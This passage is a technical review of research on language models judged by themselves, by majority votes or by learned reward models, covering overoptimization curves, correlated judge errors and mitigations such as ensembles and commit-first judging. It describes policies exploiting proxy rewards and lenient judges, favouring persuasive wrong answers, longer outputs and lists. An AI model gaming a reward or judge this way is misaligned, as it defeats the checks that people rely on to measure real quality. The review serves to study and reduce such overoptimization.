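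The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training. He and colleagues argue that a large enough vote always finds the policy's most probable answer, and that rewarding that answer keeps it the most probable. When they trained on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote, the majority answer never changed. Small votes are less reliable. If a question has two possible answers with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, a vote of seven picks the less probable one 39% of the time. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes problems whose majority answer switches back and forth during training before a wrong answer takes over and the correct one disappears from the samples.

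These reversals make the outcome more random when answers are nearly tied, but they do not favour the correct answer. For questions with two possible answers, *Co-RL* (2026) proves that the average update favours whichever answer is currently more probable, and that training cannot settle on a mixture of the two. Hwang and Hwang analyse a related reward, the probability that another sample gives the same answer. Without assuming a stable majority, they prove that under exact average updates and weak exploration, almost every starting policy concentrates on its initially most probable answer.

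### When confidence and correctness disagree

Across many questions, the final accuracy is the share of questions on which the right answer led at the start. This can be higher or lower than the starting accuracy. Suppose the right answer leads with probability 0.60 on 30 of 100 questions. On the other 70, a wrong answer leads with 0.25 and the right one has 0.20. With β = 1 and votes large enough to find the leading answer, He and colleagues' formula gives:

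| Fully optimized rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Accuracy rises and then falls, although no majority answer changes. The policy quickly becomes more reliable on the 30 questions where it was already mostly right, but the losses on the other 70 eventually outweigh that gain. A few dozen samples would almost always have included a right answer to any of the 100 questions at the start, but in the limit of training no number of samples produces one for those 70.

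Taking more votes does not help on those 70 questions, because it only makes the leading answer more likely to win. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that a test set made up mostly of questions where the right answer leads can hide this. The size of the majority gives some indication of whether its answer is wrong. For one trained model in *RESTRAIN* (2025), the chance that the majority answer was right fell as its number of votes fell, almost in proportion, so a developer could leave out questions with a small majority. A wrong answer that the model gives consistently would still pass this filter.

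Exploration can stop a policy from abandoning minority answers. Hwang and Hwang combine the agreement reward with a pull toward giving all n answers equal probability. When the strength of this pull is below 1/n, only policies concentrated on one answer are stable. Above n/(4(n − 1)), the policy always spreads out evenly. Between these limits, which are 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers, the outcome depends on the starting policy. They also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike never changes how the answers rank by probability, so a right answer in second place remains second. In their test on 128 maths problems, a bonus for rare answers raised the share of problems with a right answer among 32 samples from 56% to 71%, but accuracy on a single sample was 37% with the bonus and 48% without it.

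Changing the order requires a signal that treats right and wrong answers differently, which another model's vote can provide. In the equations of *Co-RL*, each of two models moves toward the right answer when the other's vote is usually right. With two possible answers and equal learning rates, it follows by symmetry that both models end up right if their starting probabilities of being right average more than one half, and both end up wrong if the average is lower. For example, a model that starts at 0.3 ends up right if its partner starts at 0.8, but both end up wrong if the partner starts at 0.6.

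All these results treat each question separately. A real language model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one can change its leading answer to another, as Hwang and Hwang observed. That change can correct an error or spread it.

### Judges with random and systematic errors

Training on accept/reject verdicts has a more hopeful theory. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, suppose that a judge accepts each right answer with one fixed probability and each wrong answer with another, deciding afresh every time. Let J be the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In their model of group relative policy optimization, the probability w of a wrong answer changes at the rate

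dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, accuracy rises to 100%, and a noisy judge only makes this take longer. If J is negative, accuracy falls to zero. An answer with no probability at the start stays at zero, because the policy never writes it and so never earns a reward for it.

This differs from the earlier example of a judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.2, where correctness could not exceed 66%, because that judge always gave the same answer the same verdict. The wrong answers it accepted therefore earned full reward every time. In Rad and colleagues' model, all wrong answers earn the same average reward, which is lower than that of right answers. Training generally favours the answers with the highest acceptance rate, so the average acceptance rate of wrong answers can be misleading.

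Suppose the judge accepts right answers 90% of the time and ordinary wrong answers 15% of the time, but accepts a persuasive kind of wrong answer 95% of the time. The policy starts with 30% right answers, 69% ordinary wrong ones and 1% persuasive wrong ones. With β = 0.1 and the reference policy reset each round:

| Fully optimized rounds | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's approval rate | 38% | 90% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
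| Accuracy | 30% | 95% | 80% | 48% | 3% |
| False-positive rate on current wrong answers | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At the start J is 0.74, which looks very safe. The first round removes nearly all the ordinary wrong answers, so most of the wrong answers left are persuasive ones. J is then slightly negative, and accuracy declines from that point on. Rad and colleagues note that the two error rates may change during training and that J gives only the current direction. A developer who measured J only before training would expect accuracy to keep rising.

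Experiments with artificial noise mostly test the favourable case, because random errors give the policy nothing to exploit. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best unit-test score during training was 0.89 when the verifier's rate of each kind of error was 5%, and 0.87 when it was 30%. At 50%, where verdicts carry no information, the best score was 0.78. These are mostly single runs, but they agree with the prediction that moderate random noise does little harm.

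### Judges that see the answer first

A self-verifier's errors are seldom random, because it reads the answer it is judging and may find the reasoning convincing. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, begins with an identity for the judge–truth gap. The judge approves accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) of all answers by accepting right ones, and (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate by accepting wrong ones. Subtracting accuracy gives

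gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

For the judge tabulated in the first section, the gap is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.11. The gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, so false approval can add at most 80 percentage points when the policy is right 20% of the time and 10 points when it is right 90% of the time.

This ceiling must hold because approval cannot exceed 100%, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. It becomes a testable prediction only if it is computed from the policy's accuracy before training, because the gap can exceed that figure if training makes the policy worse. A small gap is also weak evidence of a good judge, since a judge that accepts everything has a gap of only five points when the policy is right 95% of the time.

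A different limit applies if the judge works out its own answer without using the candidate and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate is at most its own error rate on the questions where the candidate is wrong. A judge that exceeds this limit must have let the candidate influence its answer. In Zhou's experiments the limit was 7%, but a judge told to recompute the solution accepted 72% of wrong answers. Commit-first judging reduced this to 1%.

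The limit depends on the judge's accuracy on those particular questions. Zhou made the policy answer without working through the problem, which kept it near 20% accuracy, while the same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge. Without such a difference, the protection can disappear. Suppose the policy gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. A judge that answers exactly as the policy does will accept each answer at those same rates. Its reward is then the probability that another sample agrees. Hwang and Hwang analysed this agreement reward, and training on it entrenches the most common answer. Having the judge commit to an answer first prevents the candidate from swaying it, but does not remove a misconception that it shares with the policy.

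Like majority voting, exact matching works only for questions with short, definite answers. To grade a letter of condolence, a model could write its own letter first and then judge whether the candidate is as good, but that judgment would again depend on how convincing the candidate was to the model.

### Why a panel of judges may not help

Requiring several judges to agree filters out fewer wrong answers when the judges tend to accept the same ones. Zhou assumes that each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer never falls as the answer becomes more plausible, that plausibility is the same for all judges, and that the judges decide independently given an answer's plausibility. Suppose half of the wrong answers are plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their errors were unrelated, all three would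 accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but they accept 36.5%, mostly the plausible ones. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, all three accept 73%.

Zhou proves that this extends to any monotone rule, one where an extra vote to accept can never turn acceptance into rejection. Unanimity, majority voting and weighted averages with a cut-off are all monotone. A panel using such a rule never becomes less likely to accept an answer as the answer becomes more plausible, and its chance of accepting approaches 1 wherever every judge's chance does.

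The proof depends on the shared scale. If one judge prefers long answers and another prefers short ones, a change that makes the first more likely to accept an answer can make the second less likely to. Suppose the first accepts 90% of long wrong answers and 10% of short ones, and the second does the reverse. If their verdicts are independent at each length, both accept only 9% of wrong answers of either kind. The argument also does not apply to a judge that runs the code, if its verdict does not depend on how plausible the code looks. Under a unanimity rule, the panel never accepts more wrong answers than its strictest member does. The theorem therefore shows that a panel cannot repair a blind spot common to all its members, and whether real judges have one is an empirical question. In Zhou's data, three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared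 with about 497 expected from independent errors. This is evidence that their errors are correlated, but most of the unanimous errors would have occurred without the correlation because each judge was lenient.

### Conditions for improvement

These results suggest four conditions under which training a model on its own verdicts improves its answers. A developer can directly control one of them, the amount of optimization, but checking the other three requires knowing which answers are correct.

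- Good answers must be within the policy's reach. Huang and colleagues' lower bound makes the cost of sharpening grow with the coverage coefficient, and in Rad and colleagues' model an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Exploration relaxes this only when learning about one answer carries over to others.
- The judge must accept right answers more often than the wrong answers the policy *currently* writes. This is Rad and colleagues' condition that J be positive, and it has to hold throughout training. For majority voting, He and colleagues' theorem requires the right answer to be the most common one from the start.
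- The judge's errors must not depend on the candidate. Zhou's independence bound then limits false acceptances to the judge's own error rate, which has to be low on the questions that the policy gets wrong.
- Optimization must be limited. With the weights that He and colleagues use, a reward between zero and one can reduce an answer's probability by at most a factor of e^(1/β) per round. At β = 1, a right answer that the judge rejects keeps at least 37% of its probability after one round. With a fixed reference policy that floor holds however long training lasts, but if the reference is reset every round, the right answer can eventually vanish.

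## Experiments with learned reward models and a known standard

The first systematic measurements of this rise and fall, made in 2021 and 2022, used learned reward models instead of self-verifiers. Experimenters could hold these models fixed during optimization, vary their size and training data, and compare their scores with a known standard.

### A large model in place of human raters

Having people rate answers at every stage of optimization would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and scored pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer always labeled as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy against one proxy at a time and scored the results with the gold model.

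One of their prompts was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. Khalaf and colleagues liken this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimates the item's value.

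With 30,000 samples, the proxy picked "a pothole" as the best answer, and the gold model gave it 0.55, slightly more than it gave the sponge. The gold model, which is the standard in this experiment, therefore makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want.

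### Where the curves peak

Individual prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a gold score of zero for that policy, Gao and colleagues fitted:

best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and between proxies. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how fast further optimization erodes the gain. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β − β log d, which gives:

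| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Small changes in β greatly change the best N. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 12 samples with a gain of 0.63 standard deviations. If β is 0.2 instead, it peaks at about 1,400 samples with a gain of 1.25. Overshooting the peak reduces the gain only slightly in the second case, because KL grows with the logarithm of N, and 60,000 samples would still give a gain of 1.16. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

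Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold near the start of training. Both formulas also fall without limit as d grows, which is impossible if true quality has a lowest value. The formulas summarize results within the range that the experiments covered and do not replace the theorems about how errors in the highest scores shape the curve.

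### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked later and at a higher value. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size, while β fell roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

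A larger policy did not exploit the same proxy any faster. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the larger policy had less to gain. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

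More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a scaling law for the number of comparisons, M. It repeats the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-N reached, with N up to 8,192, grew linearly with √(log M). At that rate, matching the gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M fits almost equally well and would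 put the figure at 150 million.

Their theory treats the true quality of answers as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. It proves that no policy within a KL budget of K can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula implies that a developer should let K grow with log M, because optimization beyond that point has no further information to draw on. It explains the height of the peak better than the fall after it. In the construction that comes close to this bound, the proxy equals the expected true quality given the comparisons, so optimizing it harder never lowers true quality on average. Real proxies have no such guarantee.

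### Maths problems with an answer key

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues reported a similar decline on tasks with known correct answers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), a year before Gao and colleagues. They introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models to solve them. For each training problem they sampled 100 solutions, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a verifier on those labels. When the verifier chose among sampled solutions to new problems, the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter models improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search finds more solutions that fool the verifier.

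Larger samples helped more when the answer returned was the most common one among the solutions the verifier scored highest. With 100 samples, voting among the top three to five solutions worked best, and with 3,200 samples, voting among the top 30 did. Under such a vote, a wrong solution with the highest score determines the result only if other high-scoring solutions reach the same answer. Voting does not help when most of the high-scoring solutions make the same mistake.

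In their 2025 paper on best-of-N, Huang and colleagues tested reward models that other developers had already released. With OASST, a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K first rose and then fell as N grew, for several policies. They also compared four reward models on one policy, Phi-3-Mini, at N = 8,192. The table gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to the policy's ordinary answers:

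| Reward model | Best-of-N | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The same search made results worse with the weakest reward model and considerably better with the strongest. Inference-time pessimism, the method that limits how much more probable any answer can become, prevented the loss with OASST and did little harm with the others. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best setting of β, which requires an answer key to find. The four reward models differ in more than size, so the table does not isolate the effect of size.

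### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Reward models may fail on answers unlike those they have learned to score, so a developer could lower the scores of such answers. Yu, Wu and Block do this with a second network in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). They sample ordinary answers from the policy and train the network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network's error is small on answers similar to its training examples and large on unusual ones, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score. Training the network requires only questions and sampled answers, not correctness labels.

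They tested the method, which they call caution, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and OASST as the reward model. The second network learned only from GSM8K questions. The other two test sets were MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
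|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two sets, picking the most familiar answer worked better than any use of the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, plain best-of-N with 512 samples was almost always wrong.

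Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was a long solution with a wrong result that was not in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. On a different question, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. When Yu and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 ranged from 71% with no penalty to 81% at the best weight. A more accurate second network gave slightly worse protection because it also reproduced the representations of unusual answers well.

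### Several reward models at once

Combining several reward models helps when an answer fools some of them but not others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same labels from a gold model, using different random seeds. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either rule, the gold model's score did not decline in best-of-N up to 12,500 samples, even after they flipped a quarter of the labels. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

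Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. Reward model ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but even the more varied ensembles had flaws that every member shared. After reinforcement learning against one of these ensembles, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for summary quality.

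### When the verifier is the model itself

A self-verifier is likely to share more mistakes with the policy than any of these reward models did. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a reward model overrates answers favoured by another model from the same pretraining run, and a self-verifier shares all of its pretraining with the policy. If both have the same misconception, the resulting wrong answer will be common. The verifier can then go wrong with only a few samples, and quality may never rise. Caution would not catch this answer, because the policy gives it often enough that it looks familiar.

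A verifier can also benefit from being similar to the policy. Cobbe and colleagues got slightly better results when they started the verifier from the fine-tuned policy's weights instead of the original language model's, perhaps because those weights already reflected the kind of solutions it had to score. However, unlike a model that simply judges itself, their verifier then learned from correctness labels on the policy's own solutions, which could teach it where the policy tends to go wrong.

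A self-verifier may also change during training, whereas the reward models in these experiments all stayed fixed. Gao and colleagues did calculate the effect of replacing the proxy during training. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k, provided that α and β stay constant. The calculation assumes that each new proxy learns from fresh labels on the policy's latest answers. A self-verifier that changes with the policy receives no new labels, so the calculation gives no reason to expect the same benefit.

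A self-verifier has no separate data from which it learned to judge. A developer with a weak reward model can collect more comparisons and hold some out to test it, but neither option is available with self-judgment. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on such held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well. Aouad and colleagues' bound does not apply to a self-verifier, which relies on whatever the policy's weights already contain. The bound assumes that everything known about quality comes from the comparisons, so with no comparisons (M = 0) it allows no gain.

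Direct alignment methods are an intermediate case because they train the policy on labelled comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, and so did a quadratic in d, like their best-of-N formula, to about the same degree. Overoptimization therefore does not require a separate reward model, but these policies still learned from outside labels, which a self-verifier does not have.

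## Experiments in which a model picks the best of its own answers

A model can pick the answer it judges best from its own samples without labels or further training. In experiments, the true quality of the chosen answers has risen, levelled off or fallen, depending on the model, the task and how the model gives its verdict.

### How much a model gains from its own verdicts

In 2024 Song and colleagues measured the benefit for 21 base models (models without instruction tuning) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in the GSM8K test set and judged each answer once. The researchers discarded the low-scoring answers and compared the accuracy of the remaining answers with that of all the answers. When the models wrote a short justification before accepting or rejecting an answer, the gain ranged from zero to 4.1 percentage points. Llama-3 70B, for example,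 went from 74.2% to 78.1%, while the weakest models gained almost nothing.

Because a strong model has fewer errors left to remove, Song and colleagues also expressed the gain on each question as a share of the distance to perfect accuracy, and averaged that share over questions. This relative gap grew with pretraining computation. In the Qwen-1.5 family, with answers marked out of ten and a pass mark of eight, it rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 15% at 72 billion. However, the 7-billion model (5.5%) had a smaller gap than the 4-billion one (6.9%), and the chat versions of the same family showed no upward trend.

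A model catches partly different errors when it judges answers in different formats. For Qwen-2 72B, each of three judging formats gave a gain of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gain of 3.7 points.

Most models gained nothing from judging their own completed 4×4 sudoku grids, even though checking a grid takes only a few comparisons. The largest exception was Qwen-2 72B, whose accuracy rose from 9% to 26%. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen worked checks of maths problems in pretraining but not of sudoku, so the smaller ones could not check a grid even when given the rules.

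### Questions of fact

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the same kind of filtering changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.8 points. The models answered between 6% and 46% of these questions correctly, so they had plenty of room to improve. Song and colleagues had expected this result, reasoning that a model that never learned a fact has nothing to check an answer against.

Davidson and colleagues' experiments with invented facts complicate that explanation. Their models learned to verify a fact before they could state it, which implies three stages. With little exposure to a fact, a model can neither verify nor state it; with more, it can only verify it; and with enough, it can do both. The gap between the two abilities exists only in the middle stage, but it can reopen, because further training on unrelated facts damaged the ability to state a fact much more than the ability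 to verify it.

Davidson and colleagues found the same stages in commercial models by testing them on facts that the web covers to different degrees: share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but when checking scores it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones. This gap between answering and checking had closed for share prices from recent years. On lottery numbers, the models never reached the third stage.

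They propose that the models in the Natural Questions test showed no gap because they had already reached that third stage. That cannot be the full explanation, because even the best of those models got more than half of the questions wrong. The figures would fit better if the models knew some facts well and others not at all, with few in between. The methods also differed. Song and colleagues asked for an immediate verdict on the model's own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues let their models reason first and supplied the wrong answers themselves. A model's own wrong answers are probably harder for it to reject, because it already rates them as likely. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-N, so their results do not show how much selection would help in the middle stage.

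### Why stronger models may gain less

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) paired 37 models as solvers and judges on nine benchmarks. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. On average, the gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, slightly larger when they judged answers from models in the same family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Maths and logic puzzles gave larger gains than tasks that depend on recalled knowledge, which is consistent with the Natural Questions result.

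The Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, which were trained to reason at length, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families did benefit. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that the relative gap grows with scale, which came from base models that did not reason at length. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves few errors for a separate check to find. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older families. The explanation is plausible, but counting phrases cannot establish that the checks removed any errors.

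When Song and colleagues retrained Qwen-1.5 models on the models' own filtered answers, the gain from filtering again similarly fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. In the two smaller models, part of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format. Retraining made the models more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts. This decline disappeared when the researchers filtered with the answer key but persisted when they used a larger model as the judge, which suggests that it came from training on wrong answers the judge had accepted.

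Lu and colleagues also attribute their results partly to favouritism. Judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more similar to the judge's own, and better solvers accepted more of their own errors. But the errors a strong model still makes may be hard for any verifier to catch. Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong answers more often passed even fixed programming tests, which cannot favour a style of reasoning. On the benchmark HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. When a strong model judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker solvers, whose errors are easier to catch. This difference in strength may therefore explain some of the advantage of cross-family judging in these averages.

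### Rising approval, flat quality

Zhou tested selection by a self-judge on 120 recent programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged all 1,920 without seeing the hidden unit tests. For each search size up to 16, Zhou picked at random among the programs the judge accepted.

| | One program | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves the chosen program | 47% | 88% |
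| Chosen program passes the hidden tests | 27% | 29% |
| Judge–truth gap | 0.20 | 0.59 |

The 95% confidence interval for the final gap is 0.51 to 0.67, and repeating the experiment with newly generated programs gave similar values. The success rate as measured by the judge nearly doubled with the search, but the true success rate rose by two percentage points.

This is a plateau, not a decline. The rise in approval is weak evidence for any conclusion, because a larger search gives the judge more chances to accept a program. A judge that accepted programs at random 47% of the time would have approved at least one of 16 almost every time, and the pass rate would have stayed at 27%. A decline was also unlikely because the experiment used accept/reject selection, under which success normally levels off.

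The small gain is surprising because the judge's verdicts were better than chance. In a separate audit of single programs that the same model wrote for the same problems, 30% were correct, and the judge accepted about 88% of the correct programs and 45% of the incorrect ones. About 46% of the accepted programs were therefore correct, a verifier gain of 16 points by Lu and colleagues' measure.

Differences in difficulty between problems probably account for most of the discrepancy. Suppose a policy always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then 82% of accepted answers are correct, a verifier gain of 32 points, but using the judge to choose among answers to the same problem gains nothing, because those answers are all right or all wrong. Lu and colleagues showed that their measure correlates with the improvement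 from actual resampling, with up to ten attempts per problem. This supports using the measure to rank pairs of models, but not to estimate the size of the improvement. The flat pass rate in Zhou's test likewise reflects the judge's mistakes only on problems that had both passing and failing programs among their 16.

Zhou then gave the same programs to other judges. With 16 programs to choose from, the gap was 0.38 for the larger Qwen3-8B and 0.52 for Gemma-3-12B. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of −0.11 under a strict instruction and +0.72 under a lenient one, so a small or negative gap can come from a judge that rejects nearly everything.

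### Making the judge commit first

Commit-first judging reduced the gap for a judge that could solve the problems. Because two correct programs need not match, Zhou could not use the exact comparison that works for maths answers. The judge instead sketched its own solution before scoring the candidate, or, in a control experiment, wrote a complete program. The table gives the gap with 16 programs to choose from:

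| Qwen3 judge | No commitment | Sketch first | Full program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 4B | – | 0.31 | – |
| 8B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 14B | – | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The 1.7B judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, so committing to one gave it a bad standard to judge by. The harm was small, about six of the 120 problems, but it appeared in both versions of the test. The improvement for the 8B judge was clearer, with a confidence interval for the reduction of 0.06 to 0.24. The 4B and 14B judges have no figures without commitment, so the evidence that committing first helps able judges on this task comes mainly from the 8B model. Since the policy was always Qwen3-1.7B, the 1.7B judge was the only one in the table judging its own model's answers, and committing first made it worse.

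In a smaller test, Ministral-3-8B wrote 16 answers to each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and judged them itself. The gap reached 0.35. A fifth of the answers were cut off and nearly a third had no readable result, but among the 300 complete and readable answers, the gap for a single answer was still 0.14. The model therefore approves too many of its own answers, but the gap alone is not enough to determine whether the accuracy of the chosen answers rose, stalled or fell.

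### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Selecting answers by majority vote can raise accuracy, but only up to a point. Iyengar analysed public data in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 128 problems from the MATH benchmark 10,000 times each. A single answer was right 27% of the time on average. Majority voting raised accuracy to about 43%, where it levelled off, even though at least one sample was right for 98% of the problems. On 44 of the 128 problems, the model gave the right answer too rarely for it to win the vote.

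A judge that reads each answer separately could in principle pick out such rare successes, but judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. The eight judges in Iyengar's MATH-500 data accepted 51% of the 11,015 wrong answers on average. If they had all erred independently at that rate, only about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more judges, but a third were. Zhou found the same tendency in code, where 16% of the wrong programs were accepted by all three judges, which came from two model families. That is 2.4 times the rate expected from independent errors.

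Scoring answers on a finer scale than accept or reject does not reliably solve the problem either. Iyengar also selected answers using Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that combines many weak verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of samples, compared with about 81% when judges only accepted or rejected answers. On the science questions of GPQA, the top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for an answer accepted by a single judge call.

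### Where stricter selection makes answers worse

The clearest declines under self-judgment are in the GSM8K results of Song and colleagues. In one format, the model gave an immediate verdict, and its probability of saying "Correct" was the score. The researchers kept the top 30% or top 20% of answers to each question, filters about as strict in KL divergence as best-of-8 and best-of-12, respectively.

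| Model | All answers | Top 30% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3 70B | 74.2% | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 30.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3% | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | 61.8% | 58.3% |

For Qwen-1.5 14B, accuracy fell throughout as the filter tightened. More often, accuracy rose and then dropped slightly. The stricter filter gave lower accuracy than the looser one for 20 of the 21 models, usually by less than half a point. Most models were therefore past their peak but still well above their starting accuracy.

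The decline depended on how the model gave its verdict. When Qwen-1.5 14B wrote a justification first, filtering raised its accuracy by 1.8 points. With marks from 1 to 10, the gain generally kept growing as the pass mark rose. But 10 was the most common mark for every model whose marks Song and colleagues plotted, so many answers passed even at the highest pass mark.

Knock-out tournaments allow stricter selection, with five rounds reducing 32 answers to one. Each round generally improved accuracy less than the one before. Song and colleagues attribute this to the wrong answers that survive, because a growing share of them are errors that the judge tends to favour. After five rounds, 18 of the 21 models were still more accurate than at the start, and Yi-1.5 9B gained the most, at 7.8 points. The other three were 0.4 to 1.0 points less accurate than at the start, differences small enough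 to be noise.

These searches covered few answers. The tournaments stopped at 32 and Zhou's selection at 16, whereas accuracy with Cobbe and colleagues' trained verifier rose until about 400 samples and then fell.

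## Experiments in which a model is trained on its own verdicts

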